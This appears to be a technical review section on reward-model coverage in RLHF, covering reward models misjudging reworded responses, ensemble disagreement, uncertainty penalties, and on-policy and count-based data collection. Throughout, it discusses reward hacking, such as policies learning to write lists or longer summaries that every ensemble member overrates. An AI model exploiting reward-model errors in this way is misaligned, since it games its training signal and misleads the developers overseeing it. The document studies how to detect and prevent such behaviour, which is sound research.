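Each definition of coverage implies a prediction about which responses a reward model will misjudge. If tokens matter most, a reward model should be less accurate on unusual wording. If features or embeddings matter more, it should stay accurate on new wording but be less accurate on new content. Researchers usually test such predictions on pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. They alter the text and check whether the reward model still scores the better response higher, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

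### Rewards from tokens and rewards from features

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of reward model built from the same language model with the same data and loss. The usual kind, an *explicit reward model*, calculates its score from features. An *implicit reward model* uses DPO's implicit reward, which is calculated from token probabilities.

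In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which they marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from four small language models, then reworded the responses. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly, even on new prompts. On the reworded responses, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%.

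A score of 2% is far worse than guessing, so the implicit models had learned something that pointed the wrong way. The explanation lies in how one training step affects other responses. If the features stay fixed, a step on one comparison changes an explicit model's score for a new response in proportion to

h_new · (h⁺ − h⁻),

where h_new, h⁺ and h⁻ are the features of the new, preferred and rejected responses. A paraphrase with similar features to the preferred response therefore gains along with it. In an implicit model, the probabilities of the next token have to sum to 1. If training raises "Yes" from 40% to 70%, all the other openings, including "Sure", must share 30% instead of 60%. Razin and colleagues prove that with fixed features and one-token responses, an implicit model gets exactly 50% on tokens it hasn't seen in training, however close their meanings are to familiar ones.

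In a direct test of the features, the direction that best separates preferred from rejected responses in the training data ranked the paraphrases correctly every time for instruction-tuned models and about 97% of the time for the others. This is what feature coverage predicts, though agreement and disagreement are especially easy to separate.

The results on real data are less clear-cut. The table gives average accuracy for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

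| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | New examples from the same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (maths) | New examples from the same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH (maths) | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
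| RewardMATH (maths) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models are less robust than explicit ones to changes of wording. Their maths results support this better than their chat results do. In maths, the two kinds of model start with the same accuracy and then differ by 47 points after the wording changes. On chat, explicit models lost more accuracy than implicit ones (8.7 points against 4.4) when GPT-4.1 paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish, and stayed ahead only because they had started ahead. Razin and colleagues attribute that initial lead to wording too, since new examples from the same source express similar content in different words.

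Features don't always help. After training on chat, the implicit models did better than the explicit ones on maths and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. The implicit models also did better on maths and code than on familiar chat. The maths and code pairs may be easier, so a change in accuracy between two test sets doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity.

Another possible reason for the implicit models' weakness is that they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which the model must find a closed route through every point of a network. An implicit model picked the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs but never generated a correct one, so a model can judge answers that it has practically no chance of writing.

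### Changing the words but not the answer

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) made 28 kinds of change to RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs for testing reward models. The changes included added quotation marks, typing errors, paraphrases, and translation into Spanish and back. None of these should change which response is better, yet reward models of all kinds, large and small, lost accuracy, and some fell below 50%. Among seven leading models with a numerical output, the most accurate on the original text lost its lead under 18 of the 28 kinds of change.

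Reward models can use formatting as a shortcut for judging answers. In RewardBench's maths problems, the correct solution always gives its answer in a box, and the wrong one always gives it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. Razin and colleagues used the same problems for their 98.8% result, so formatting may have contributed to that result too.

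Wu and colleagues then trained two reward models of their own. One used standard training. The other also had to give each response y and its paraphrase ỹ similar scores, because its loss included the term

α × (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

The table shows accuracy before and after the changes.

| Prompts | Standard training | With the paraphrase term |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
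| Harder chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Maths and code | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

With the paraphrase term, accuracy fell less in every row, including for kinds of change that the model hadn't trained on. This is partly because its accuracy started lower, and on safety prompts the standard model was still more accurate after the changes.

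Paraphrasing lowered the standard model's chat score by only 5.0 points, while the other changes lowered it by an average of 15.9. This fits token-level support quite well, because a paraphrase consists of ordinary tokens, whereas typing errors and rows of quotation marks do not. But the other changes also include misleading cues made of ordinary words, and Wu and colleagues didn't measure token probabilities. On safety prompts, paraphrasing lowered the score slightly more than the other changes did.

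The benchmark also weakly tests whether the changed text is near the original. For three of the changes, including back-translation and deleting a word, Wu and colleagues kept only versions whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original's. This doesn't guarantee the same meaning, since the deleted word might be "not". Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some automatic changes may alter the meaning, in which case a change in the reward model's preference might be correct.

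Rewording can affect judgements of things other than text. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests whether models that score a robot's behaviour against a written instruction stay consistent when the instruction is reworded. GPT-5.1's inconsistency score was 0.153 when only words changed, 0.204 when the sentence structure changed, and 0.300 when the instruction switched between describing an action and describing a goal. A model trained specifically to give rewards scored 0.034 when only words changed. The paper also found that a model can be accurate without being consistent, or the reverse.

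*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) starts with pairs that a reward model ranks correctly and looks for small edits that reverse the ranking. Tests like this show how easily an optimiser might find a mistake, but not how common mistakes are in ordinary responses.

### Accuracy on pairs and harm after training

Reward models with the same accuracy can cause very different amounts of harm. Misranking two bad responses hardly matters if the policy writes neither, but a single mistake about a kind of bad response that the policy can easily learn to write can do much more harm.

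*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared the accuracy of reward models with the quality of the language models trained on them. Accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with quality after training. A "harm-aware" version of accuracy was a better guide, particularly when measured on the prompts used for training. However, another reward model scored the quality, so people might have ranked the results differently.

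This substitution is common, and the earlier finding that a proxy agreed with a gold model on 75.91% of supported pairs and 58.10% of unsupported ones relies on it. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) shows how it can mislead. The study scored policies with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones being tested, and also with PaLM 2, a general language model that hadn't seen those data. PaLM 2's scores showed more overoptimisation, which suggests that a gold model can miss errors it shares with the proxy.

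Wu and colleagues also tested their reward models by using each to select the best of 64 responses. Responses selected by the model with the paraphrase term won up to 59% of comparisons against those selected by the standard model. The judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the paraphrases for training, so human judges would be a useful check.

When questions have right or wrong answers, researchers can check a reward against an answer key instead of a substitute judge. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used answers from four language models to adjust a reward so that its scores matched the probability of a correct answer. It then froze the reward, trained a fifth model on it, and checked 25,600 of that model's answers in each run. The average reward never exceeded the true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat during training. So a change of policy doesn't always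 make a reward unreliable. But the fifth model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and questions with an answer key leave less room for persuasive bad answers than open-ended writing does.

### Do reward models disagree where they are wrong?

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained on nearly the same comparisons from different random starting points. Its disagreement is the standard deviation of the members' scores for a response. The members should agree where the comparisons determine the reward, but their scores may vary elsewhere. Disagreement could therefore measure coverage without requiring a choice between tokens, features and embeddings.

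Early results were discouraging. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained a reward model on human judgements of summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the data, with labels drawn from those predictions. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but disagreement between its members only weakly indicated which predictions were wrong, with a rank correlation between disagreement and error of at most 0.36. When they used disagreement to choose 4,096 comparisons for labelling, the resulting model was no better than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

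Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because all of them started from the same pre-trained model. To test this, they pre-trained five language models with different random seeds and trained five reward models from each. On ordinary summaries, the largest reward models were almost equally accurate (71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points). Yet two reward models with different pre-training chose different summaries from the same 16 more than half the time. Summaries chosen by ensembles with varied pre-training beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared their pre-training and 85.3% for single reward models.

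Even in varied ensembles, the reward models shared some mistakes. In the preference data for a chat assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. In a summarisation task, the summaries doubled in length. Every model in the ensemble scored these changes as improvements, so the mistakes could not be detected by looking for disagreement between models.

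A little algebra shows why. Suppose each of K reward models makes errors that average zero and have variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Then

variance of the average score's error = s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

expected variance between the models' scores = s²(1 − ρ).

With five models, s = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the error is 0.84 and the disagreement is 0.2. Adding more models can't bring the error below 0.8. As ρ approaches 1, the disagreement approaches zero even though the error remains.

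Knowing ρ wouldn't be enough to work out how often all the models fail together. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which analyses the covariance of such errors, cites a result that correlations between pairs don't determine this rate. For example, if three models are each wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, all three could be wrong together a quarter of the time or never.

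Many methods nevertheless depend on disagreement being large wherever errors are large. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes that a function of the uncertainty bounds the size of the error. Errors shared across an ensemble violate this assumption. They are especially likely in low-compute ensembles such as the one in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), which trains ten final layers on one frozen language model. Each layer has only 2,048 weights, and all ten receive the same features. If those features don't encode whether a program deletes the user's files, the ten scores can't differ because of it.

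*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating uncertainty on the same response pairs:

- an ensemble of small networks that share fixed features;
- an ensemble that fine-tunes the language model itself through small sets of added weights;
- an implicit reward model that runs several times with random parts of its last hidden layer switched off;
- a linear reward model that uses the uncertainty norm from feature coverage, apart from a change of scale.

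*RewardUQ* gives each response a range of plausible rewards and calls a prediction confident if the ranges of the two responses being compared don't overlap. Its main score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones. The reward models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and were trained on 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. The test pairs came from RewardBench.

The linear method did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it after training on UltraFeedback. Both did well with features from a language model already trained as a reward model, but with features from a general language model they did worse than the two methods that adjust the whole model. These results support using feature coverage only when the features are suitable.

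The linear method may have more potential than these results suggest. It calculates the uncertainty of each response separately rather than relative to a reference response. The uncertainty ranges of two responses can therefore overlap because of features they share, even if the comparison data are enough to determine which response is better.

*RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning to study the estimates in isolation, so its test pairs don't include responses that a policy has learned to write because the reward model overrates them.

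### Turning disagreement into a penalty

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a penalty from disagreement. They imagine an adversary who can replace the ensemble's scores with a worse distribution of rewards, but pays λ times the KL divergence between the two. The worst outcome for the policy is an effective reward of

−λ log(average of exp(−r/λ) over the ensemble's scores r).

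For simplicity, λ here is the same as in the KL penalty on the policy. When λ is very large, the formula gives the ensemble's average score, and as λ approaches zero, it gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the average minus variance/(2λ). Earlier researchers had chosen these three rules by trial and error, but all three are versions of one formula.

The table applies these rules, with λ = 0.5, to two bad responses. Ten reward models score each response, and the true reward of both is 2.

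| Scores | Average | Lowest | Full formula | Average − variance/(2λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models give 8, two give 2 | 6.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| All ten give 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

In the first row, the normal approximation falls below every score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because the full formula is sensitive to single low scores. The variance is also hard to estimate, with a relative error of about 71% for five models. In the second row, no rule applies any penalty, because all ten models make the same mistake.

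The same paper gives a Bayesian derivation in which uncertainty *raises* the effective reward. For a normal distribution, the effective reward is the average plus variance/(2λ). Penalizing uncertainty is therefore justified by wanting protection against the worst case, not by uncertainty alone. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, and say that the variance helps only if it tracks the reward model's actual uncertainty.

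An experiment in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that penalising disagreement may not be the best use of an ensemble. The experiment trained a language model on maths problems with eight judges, of which six, three or only one were correct. A method that keeps the model's answers varied when the judges conflict was more robust than methods that penalise disagreement. But the experimenters chose which judges were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when all the judges have learned the same mistake.

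*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses the same three reward models to compute the reward and to estimate its uncertainty. If all three overrate a response, its reward rises but the estimated uncertainty stays low. An independent check would need human raters or a model trained on different data.

### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to compare token-level support, feature coverage and embedding coverage as predictors of the same reward-model errors. *RewardUQ* comes closest, but it doesn't include token-level support or distance from the data. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) is a useful template for such a study. It created 192 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets from real user prompts and examined how measures of the difference between paired datasets relate to drops in performance. However, it tested language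 models that answer prompts, not reward models that judge the answers.

A direct comparison would need preference data from an open language model, so that researchers could calculate the probability of every token. People would label the comparisons, and the researchers would train a reward model on them. The test responses would come from policies at several stages of training against that reward model, and from other models, topics and languages. Some should be cases where the measures disagree, such as these examples from earlier sections:

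| New response | Token-level support | Feature coverage | Embedding coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain explanation, after comparisons of technical and mixed ones | good | good | poor |
| A mixed explanation with a fragment of a program | good | poor | good |
| A story with a rare but plausible surname | poor | probably good | good |

For each response, the researchers would record its lowest token probability, its whole-response ratio, the uncertainty norm of its difference from a reference response, its distance to the nearest compared response, and an ensemble's disagreement about it. The embeddings should come from a frozen model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) found that a policy's hidden states for the same text differ significantly between training steps, so distances computed from those states could change even if the response stayed the same.

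New annotators would then compare each response with the reference response. With ten annotators per pair, the share who prefer one response has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, so the study would need many pairs. Overrating is the most important error, because training makes overrated responses more common. Researchers could take the 10% of responses that are least covered according to a given measure and count how many of the most overrated responses are among them. If the measure were no better than chance, about 10% of the most overrated responses would be. Researchers should count separately for responses of similar length and from the same stage of training.

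The last step would be to train policies with each measure as a penalty, match them for distance from the reference policy, and ask people to judge their responses. A measure that predicts errors well before training could still fail this test, because training would favour any bad responses it doesn't penalise.

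## What can be done when good responses lie outside the data?

A penalty on poor coverage lowers the scores of bad responses that exploit the reward model, but it also lowers the scores of good responses that go beyond the data. Suppose the best well-covered response to a prompt is correctly scored 6, and the reward model gives two unfamiliar responses a score of 8. One exploits a mistake in the reward model and should score 2, while the other is better than anything in the data and should score 10. A penalty of 3 lowers both scores to 5, so the policy writes the well-covered response instead. That response is 4 points better than the first unfamiliar response and 4 points worse than the second.

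Caution about responses outside the data may still help on average, since optimising against a reward model favours responses it scores too highly. But a developer who wants a model to improve on its data needs some way to tell good novel responses from overrated ones. The developer could use the existing comparisons more selectively or collect new ones.

### How thin data mislead in both directions

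In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) distinguish two failures that can arise by chance where data are sparse. In *Type I reward hacking*, a poor response looks good, so training makes the model write it. In *Type II reward hacking*, a good response looks poor, so training makes the model stop writing it.

A single comparison can cause either failure. If one response is better than another by 1, annotators prefer the worse one 27% of the time. If each of N comparisons includes a rare response with probability 1/N, that response appears exactly once in at least 37% of datasets. So in about 10% of datasets, the only comparison that includes the rare response favors the worse of the two responses.

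Rashidinejad and Tian construct an example of each failure, with three possible responses and rewards between 0 and 1. In the Type I example, the data cover the best response well, but DPO and two related methods still lose more than 0.15 in reward at least 10% of the time, however strong their penalties are. χPO does too if λ is at most 1/3. This doesn't contradict χPO's guarantee, which assumes that the reference policy generated the compared responses.

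In the Type II example, the starting model is already the best policy available, but its best response rarely appears in the data. Training then makes the model worse by more than 0.1, again at least 10% of the time. Pessimism doesn't prevent this, because it only guarantees performance comparable to that of the best policy the data covers. Caution usually means missing an improvement, but here the model loses an ability it already had.

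### Trusting labels less where data are thin

Rashidinejad and Tian propose a two-part remedy. The first part, POWER, evaluates each policy under an unfavourable reward function that still fits the comparisons well. Rarely compared responses get low rewards, because lowering their rewards hardly worsens the fit. POWER also drops the KL penalty, which can hold back a well-covered response just because the starting model seldom writes it. It replaces the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many responses, which gives less weight to long ones.

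In practice, POWER's loss includes a term that trains the policy to imitate the preferred responses. In the Type I example, this term outweighs the single misleading comparison. With 1,000 comparisons, any weight above about 0.005 is enough to recover the best policy. POWER also has a single-policy guarantee, but it still loses more than 0.2 in the Type II example.

The second part, *dynamic labels*, addresses Type II. Training normally treats a recorded choice as equally trustworthy throughout. Here, its label starts at 1 and gradually moves towards the value at which the comparison would stop changing the model. If annotators always made the same choice between two responses, that value is the probability the model currently assigns to the choice. The label and the model's probability therefore move towards each other. The probability moves faster for pairs that appear more often, so the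 model learns frequent comparisons before their labels have moved far.

The table shows solutions to Rashidinejad and Tian's equations at one drift rate. The starting model gives the annotators' choice a probability of 30%, and the annotators always agree.

| Share of comparisons that involve this pair | Model's final probability for the annotators' choice |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 43% |
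| 1% | 79% |
| 10% | 96% |

With rare pairs, the model keeps nearly its original opinion. A KL penalty would restrain the model on common and rare pairs alike.

This works well for a small set of recurring responses, but in a text dataset nearly every pair appears only once. If the method can still tell thin data from plentiful data, it must be because similar comparisons move the model in the same direction. The theorem treats each pair separately, so it doesn't cover this case.

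Rashidinejad and Tian tested the method on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. Two settings used comparisons from existing datasets. In the other two, the starting model generated the responses and a reward model picked the best and worst of each set. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

| Comparisons | Start | DPO | χPO | POWER | POWER with dynamic labels |
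|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing, about 7,000 | 8.0% | 18.5% | 11.1% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| Existing, about 61,000 | 4.8% | 22.5% | 13.2% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Own responses, HelpSteer2 prompts | 33.4% | 40.9% | 42.1% | 43.5% | 47.2% |
| Own responses, UltraFeedback prompts | 33.4% | 44.2% | 44.3% | 46.9% | 49.0% |

The full method did best in every row of the table, including against about ten other methods not shown. On other measures, χPO was a point ahead of it on the Arena-Hard benchmark in the third setting, and several methods had higher unadjusted win rates in the fourth. Rashidinejad and Tian say the improvement is larger when other models wrote the responses. In the table, that is true of the smaller existing dataset but not of the larger one, where the gain over DPO was 4.5 points.

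Adding dynamic labels to POWER raised its scores by 2.0 to 3.6 points. This comparison best isolates the effect of the labels, because POWER and DPO also differ in how they treat length. But only checking the responses directly could show whether the models kept good ones that the data had wrongly marked down.

Dynamic labels also depend on the starting model being right where the data are sparse. Developers have to decide how much to trust that model relative to the comparisons. If neither the model nor the data favour a good response, this method won't find it.

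### Comparing the model's own responses

New comparisons can cover responses that the old ones did not. In *on-policy* preference learning, the current model writes two responses to each prompt and an annotator picks the better one. Training on these choices produces the next model, which writes the next batch. The data distribution therefore changes with the model. If the model overrates a response and starts to write it, that response will appear in the next batch, where annotators can mark it down. They can also confirm that a new response is better.

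Kim and colleagues, whose theory suggests large savings over a fixed dataset, explain them with a recursion. Let r be the distance between the current policy's weights and the best ones. Let C(r) be the worst coverage of the best policy by any policy within that distance. After a round of n comparisons, the new distance r′ satisfies, apart from constants and logarithms,

r′² ≤ C(r)/n.

A smaller distance means better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. Suppose the starting distance is 5, each round has 100,000 comparisons, and C(r) equals its general upper limit of e^(2r).

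| Round | Distance before | C | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,000 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 2.6 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 1.01 | 0.003 |

If the starting policy wrote the responses for all 300,000 comparisons, the distance would be about 0.27. Reducing it to 0.003 would take more than 2 billion comparisons. Most of the benefit comes from the first update, because only the first batch is limited by the starting policy's poor coverage. Kim and colleagues suggest collecting more comparisons at the beginning, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters.

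The theorem assumes that rewards are linear, that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the best policy's responses vary in every feature direction. With ten features and a starting distance of 5, the omitted constants multiply the required batch size by at least 7 million. The result helps explain why repeated rounds work, but developers can't use it to decide how many labels to buy.

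In a summarisation experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a Pythia model on-policy for five rounds. In each round, the model wrote two new summaries of every post and a larger reward model labelled the better one. A second model trained with DPO for five passes over the first round's comparisons. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy model improved much more, while the second model levelled off early and then got worse. But the on-policy model received five times as many labels. Training another model on five labelled batches of summaries from the starting policy would show how much of the gain comes from better coverage.

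An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model started with a length-adjusted win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a general chat benchmark. Three rounds of on-policy DPO raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4%, compared with 41.3% after three passes over fixed data. But the fixed-data model scored 1.6 points higher on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

Reward models supplied all the training labels in both experiments. Such labels add the reward model's rankings of the policy's new responses to DPO's training data, but they contain no new human judgements, so if the reward model overrates a response, the labels repeat that error.

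### Do better policies also cover better answers?

If good policies automatically cover the best policy's responses well, developers can improve coverage just by sampling from the best model they have. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, prove a version of this for rewards between 0 and R with a KL penalty of weight λ. They measure coverage by the average ratio π*(y|x)/π(y|x) over the best policy's responses, where π* is the best policy and π the sampling policy. If no policy's log-ratio to the reference policy exceeds R/λ in size, then

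coverage ≤ 1 + κ × (shortfall of π)/λ,

where κ = (z − 1)²/(z − 1 − log z) and z = e^(2R/λ). The shortfall is how far π falls below π* on the true reward minus the KL penalty. With R = 1 and λ = 1, κ is about 9.3, so a policy with a shortfall of 0.1 has a coverage of at most 1.9. A perfect match would give 1.

The KL penalty is essential. Without it, a policy that always writes the second-best response may be almost as good as the best policy, but its coverage is infinitely bad because it never writes the best response. With a substantial penalty, this policy is much worse than the best policy because it moves too far from the reference policy.

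With the weak penalties that developers often use, the bound is of little use. At λ = 0.05, κ is about 2 × 10^17, so for a shortfall of 0.1 the bound is looser than the limit of e^(2R/λ) that follows directly from the assumption about log-ratios. Guaranteeing a coverage of 2 would require a shortfall below about 2 × 10^−19.

Huang, Li and colleagues also apply a pessimistic offline method to all the comparisons collected during online training. If the sampling policies keep improving, their average coverage of the best policy approaches 1. The offline policy's shortfall eventually falls as 1/√T after T comparisons, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of prompts or possible responses. They suggest using other models to generate some of the responses while those models perform better than the current policy, and stopping once the policy outperforms them.

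### Choosing the most informative pairs

A policy's own samples may be repetitive, so some new comparisons will be more useful than others. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt and pair of responses whose feature difference has the highest uncertainty norm, which measures how little information the existing comparisons provide about that difference. This is the same uncertainty that pessimism subtracts from a response's score, used here to choose what annotators see next.

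In the earlier example of technical and plain explanations, annotators using this method would compare the mixed explanation with and without a program. Once such pairs made up a tenth of the data, the uncertainty norm of the difference between the two versions would fall from 10 to about 3. The learner could then reward or penalise programs based on evidence.

Zhu and colleagues mention this as an implication of their theory but don't test it on text. An unrestricted search might select strange strings that no useful policy would write. Restricting it to responses sampled from the current policy would avoid most of these. The search also can't find differences that the features don't capture.

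Kim and colleagues go further and design a fixed distribution of prompts and responses that tests the features as evenly as possible. Half of each batch comes from this distribution and half from the current policy. In theory, two rounds are enough, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. With ten features, a starting distance of 10 and a permitted error of 0.1, each round needs about 100,000 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. But constructing the distribution requires solving a separate problem over all possible responses to each prompt. For text, that would need an approximation that Kim and colleagues don't provide.

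### Counting responses that never repeat

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, train the policy itself to seek out unfamiliar responses. They point out that if a model always gives the same response, another round of comparisons adds no coverage. Their method, COPO, adds a bonus to DPO's objective:

α × average of 1/√(N(x, y) + c),

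where N(x, y) is how often response y to prompt x has appeared, c is a small constant, and the average is over responses that the policy writes. A response that has appeared once earns about ten times the bonus of one that has appeared 100 times.

The formula comes from an optimistic version of the feature-based theory, which adds uncertainty to the reward instead of subtracting it. Bai and colleagues present the count bonus as equal to the uncertainty term when each response has its own feature. The bonus is generally larger, so it is best seen as an approximation. For example, with c = 0, if a policy divides its probability equally among four responses that have each appeared once, the exact term is 0.5 and the bonus is 1.

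Since long responses almost never recur, COPO estimates the count with a *coin-flipping network*. Each time a response appears, COPO attaches a list of random coin flips, each +1 or −1, and trains the network to predict the list from the response's features. If the response appears once, the best prediction is the list itself, and its squared entries average 1. If it appears four times with four different lists, the best prediction is their average, and its squared entries average about 1/4. After m appearances, the expected average is 1/m, and COPO uses the square root of this average as the bonus.

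The network has only two small hidden layers, and its input features are a frozen language model's last hidden state, so it is likely to make similar predictions for responses with similar features. A hundred similar responses therefore count roughly as a hundred appearances of one response, even if no two are worded the same. This is a form of embedding coverage and has the same problems with small edits.

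Another weakness is that training doesn't determine what the network predicts for a response unlike any it has seen. If the prediction is near zero, the method treats an entirely new response as very familiar.

In each of three rounds, Bai and colleagues had the policy write one response to each prompt in a third of UltraFeedback. A small ranking model compared this response with the two existing ones, and the best and worst of the three became the new training pair. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates after the third round. SELM, another exploration method, seeks potentially high-reward responses without counting.

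| Starting model | Start | Online DPO | SELM | COPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 15.4% | 22.2% | 24.3% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.9% | 33.2% | 34.7% | 35.5% |

COPO outperformed online DPO by 4.7 points with Zephyr and 2.4 with Llama 3. With Llama 3, however, SELM had a higher unadjusted win rate than COPO, at 34.8% against 32.9%. COPO's final win rate with Llama 3 also varied with the strength of the bonus, α. It was 33.8% with α = 0.01, 35.5% with 0.1 and 34.8% with 0.5.

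The bonus may encourage novelty unrelated to quality. In Zephyr's last round, responses grew from 1,655 to 1,739 characters and the length-adjusted win rate fell slightly. Bai and colleagues suggest that the policy had learned to write longer responses as an easy way to be novel. But online DPO's responses were almost as long, at 1,717 characters, so the bonus may not be the main cause.

### The price of new comparisons

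Extending coverage requires labels, and the first round needs the most. In Kim and colleagues' theory, the first batch must be about as large as C even when more rounds follow. Training also has to wait between rounds while human annotators work.

The labels may be consistently wrong. Kim and colleagues assume that annotators' choices reflect the true reward, and note that otherwise the learned preferences will converge to the annotators' own. Suppose an unfamiliar proof is correct but hard to follow, and annotators prefer a familiar, flawed one 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then puts the correct proof's reward 0.41 below the flawed one's. More labels would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error. Coverage would still look excellent by every measure based on the number or variety of comparisons. Using expert annotators, or giving annotators more time to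 check each proof, would help more than collecting more labels.

None of these methods helps if the model never writes the good response. Even COPO's bonus can't directly raise that response's probability until the model samples it. In that case, a developer can get the response from a person or another model and add it to the comparisons. It should appear in more than one comparison, because if an annotator wrongly rejects it in its only one, training may teach the model to avoid it.
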